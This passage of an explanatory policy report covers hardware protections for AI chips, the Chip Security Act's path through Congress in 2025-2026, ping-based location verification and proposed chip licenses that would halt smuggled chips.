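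In an openly adversarial setting, the owner doesn't mind being caught tampering and can refuse to let inspectors in. The chip then has to protect itself, which CNAS calls tamper-proofing. In the guarantee-processor design, when sensors in the enclosure detect an intrusion, the device erases its secrets or permanently disables the chip by blowing fuses. According to Ansari, the designers think reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years.

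Ansari argues that governments should aim for tamper evidence rather than perfect tamper-proofing, as nuclear inspectors do. That seems right for a treaty whose members want to remain in it. Tamper evidence is less useful against smuggling, because an inspector can't examine a chip whose location is unknown. The license on a smuggled chip therefore has to withstand any attack its new owner can pay for, even if the prospect of an inspection would have deterred that owner.

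CNAS recommended testing the protections before governments relied on them. It proposed a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security hardware of current AI chips. It also proposed export rules that would allow sales to riskier destinations as the protections improved. A regulator would learn more about a design's readiness from such tests than from the development estimates.

### The Chip Security Act

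Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Exporters would also have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

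#### The study of disabling chips

The original text also came close to licensing. It required the Commerce and Defense Departments to study further mechanisms within a year, including ways to verify a chip's workload and to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The study had to cover the costs, the effect on performance and the risk of new vulnerabilities. If Commerce then judged a mechanism appropriate, it had two years to require it on exported chips.

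Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argued that manufacturers would in effect be installing a kill switch. It warned that attackers who found a flaw in the mechanism might disable chips in hospitals or critical infrastructure, or learn the locations of chips used by the US government and military. The bill ordered only a study of ways to modify what a stolen chip can do, and an expiring license is one such way. The critics still had grounds for concern, because a favorable study would have led to a requirement.

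#### The clause on kill switches

The bill's original text had no clause about kill switches, but its supporters now point to one. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that says the bill should not be read as requiring mechanisms that may "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A geofencing mechanism would restrict a chip to certain places. A license that halts the chip when it lapses plainly fits the description as well.

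The Action Fund overstates the clause when it says that the bill "explicitly forbids" these mechanisms. The quoted words prevent officials from treating the act as a requirement to install a kill switch. They don't prohibit a chipmaker from building one, and don't seem to prevent Congress or Commerce from requiring chip licenses under another law.

#### Deadlines and options

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman has no legal background, but the quoted passages show that the committee weakened several requirements. Commerce would have a year, instead of 180 days, to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. It could accept periodic on-site audits instead of signals from the chip.

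Commerce would also have two years to assess "enhanced" mechanisms, after which it "may" require them within another two. If the bill became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027, but any enhanced mechanism might not be required until December 2030. That is close to the end of the four years CNAS allowed for hardware development.

Rehman objects that owners could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled audit, and that the bill permits but doesn't require Commerce to keep a record of each chip's location and user. A license signer would also need such a record to know whose licenses it was renewing.

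#### Its place in the defense bill

The House committee approved its version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, unnamed sources expected a Senate amendment to include it (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

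On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and congressional leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill. The final text was still to come on 4 December, so the Chip Security Act was likely to pass but was not yet law. In 2025, NVIDIA had lobbied with White House support to remove a different chip measure from that year's defense bill.

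Two other chip bills were due to join the same package. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. Neither bill would require chips to check for a license.

### Whether location checks are feasible

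The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review on 12 November that NVIDIA's representatives had reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

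The account is weak evidence by itself, because Foster supports the bill and said NVIDIA never put this in writing, and the company didn't respond to the magazine's questions. But the association's objection covers only part of the bill, because Commerce could choose facility inspections or statements from companies, neither of which needs new technology.

The technical option is a ping, in which a trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometers, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. It can't be in Beijing, which is about 4,300 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 28 milliseconds.

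A slow reply could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network, so the check can confirm that a chip is close but can't show that it is far away. The result is reliable only if the chip's signing key stays inside the chip.

Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that such a system would need several dozen servers and cost less than a million dollars to set up and maintain over several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, describes location verification as a key proposal for enforcing export controls.

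On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. Three days later, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

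The announcement supports Foster's claim that NVIDIA can track chips when customers cooperate. It doesn't show how well the tracking would work against an owner who wanted to deceive NVIDIA. If a chip stopped reporting, NVIDIA would face the same uncertainty as it would after a missed license renewal, but the chip would keep running.

### From location checks to chip licenses

Regulators can use location verification to find out where a chip is, whereas a chip license controls whether it can run. If a chip turns up in the wrong country, a location check might lead to an investigation or a block on the buyer's next order, but the smuggled chip would still do as much computing as before.

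Chip licensing and location verification could share much of the same infrastructure. Both need a chip with its own key, servers that can check the chip's signature and a record of who owns it. After confirming a chip's location, the server could send back a license for another week. Ansari reports that Brass and Aarne describe a similar idea called region locking, in which a chip stops working if it can't verify its location.

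The chip would need additional protected parts, though. It would have to check the license, record which licenses it had used, measure its own use and halt when the allowance ran out. The owner could no longer be the one who installs the software, or be able to remove it. On current chips, these functions would have to be in signed firmware, for which Petrie's six-month estimate is the best available guide. To hold up against a well-funded owner, they would need the stronger hardware that CNAS expected to take years.

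Licensing would also make errors more serious. Under the committee's version of the Chip Security Act, the reporting rule must allow a reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism that fails to confirm a chip's location, and the chip works normally in the meantime. With a license, the owner would have to fix the problem before the chip's reserve ran out. Before requiring licenses, a government would therefore need a signer with secure keys, enough capacity to renew on time, a way to issue emergency licenses and rules for refusing a renewal.

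A licensing requirement would probably need new legal authority, because the Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches makes it a poor basis for requiring chips to stop working. A chipmaker could introduce licenses without waiting for a law, just as NVIDIA made its tracking software a condition for neoclouds. But NVIDIA opposes remote disabling, and its main commercial reason to accept it would be to reach buyers whom export controls otherwise exclude. If Congress bars Blackwell sales to China for 18 months with no exception for chips with built-in licenses, adding licenses would not win NVIDIA any Blackwell sales there during that time.
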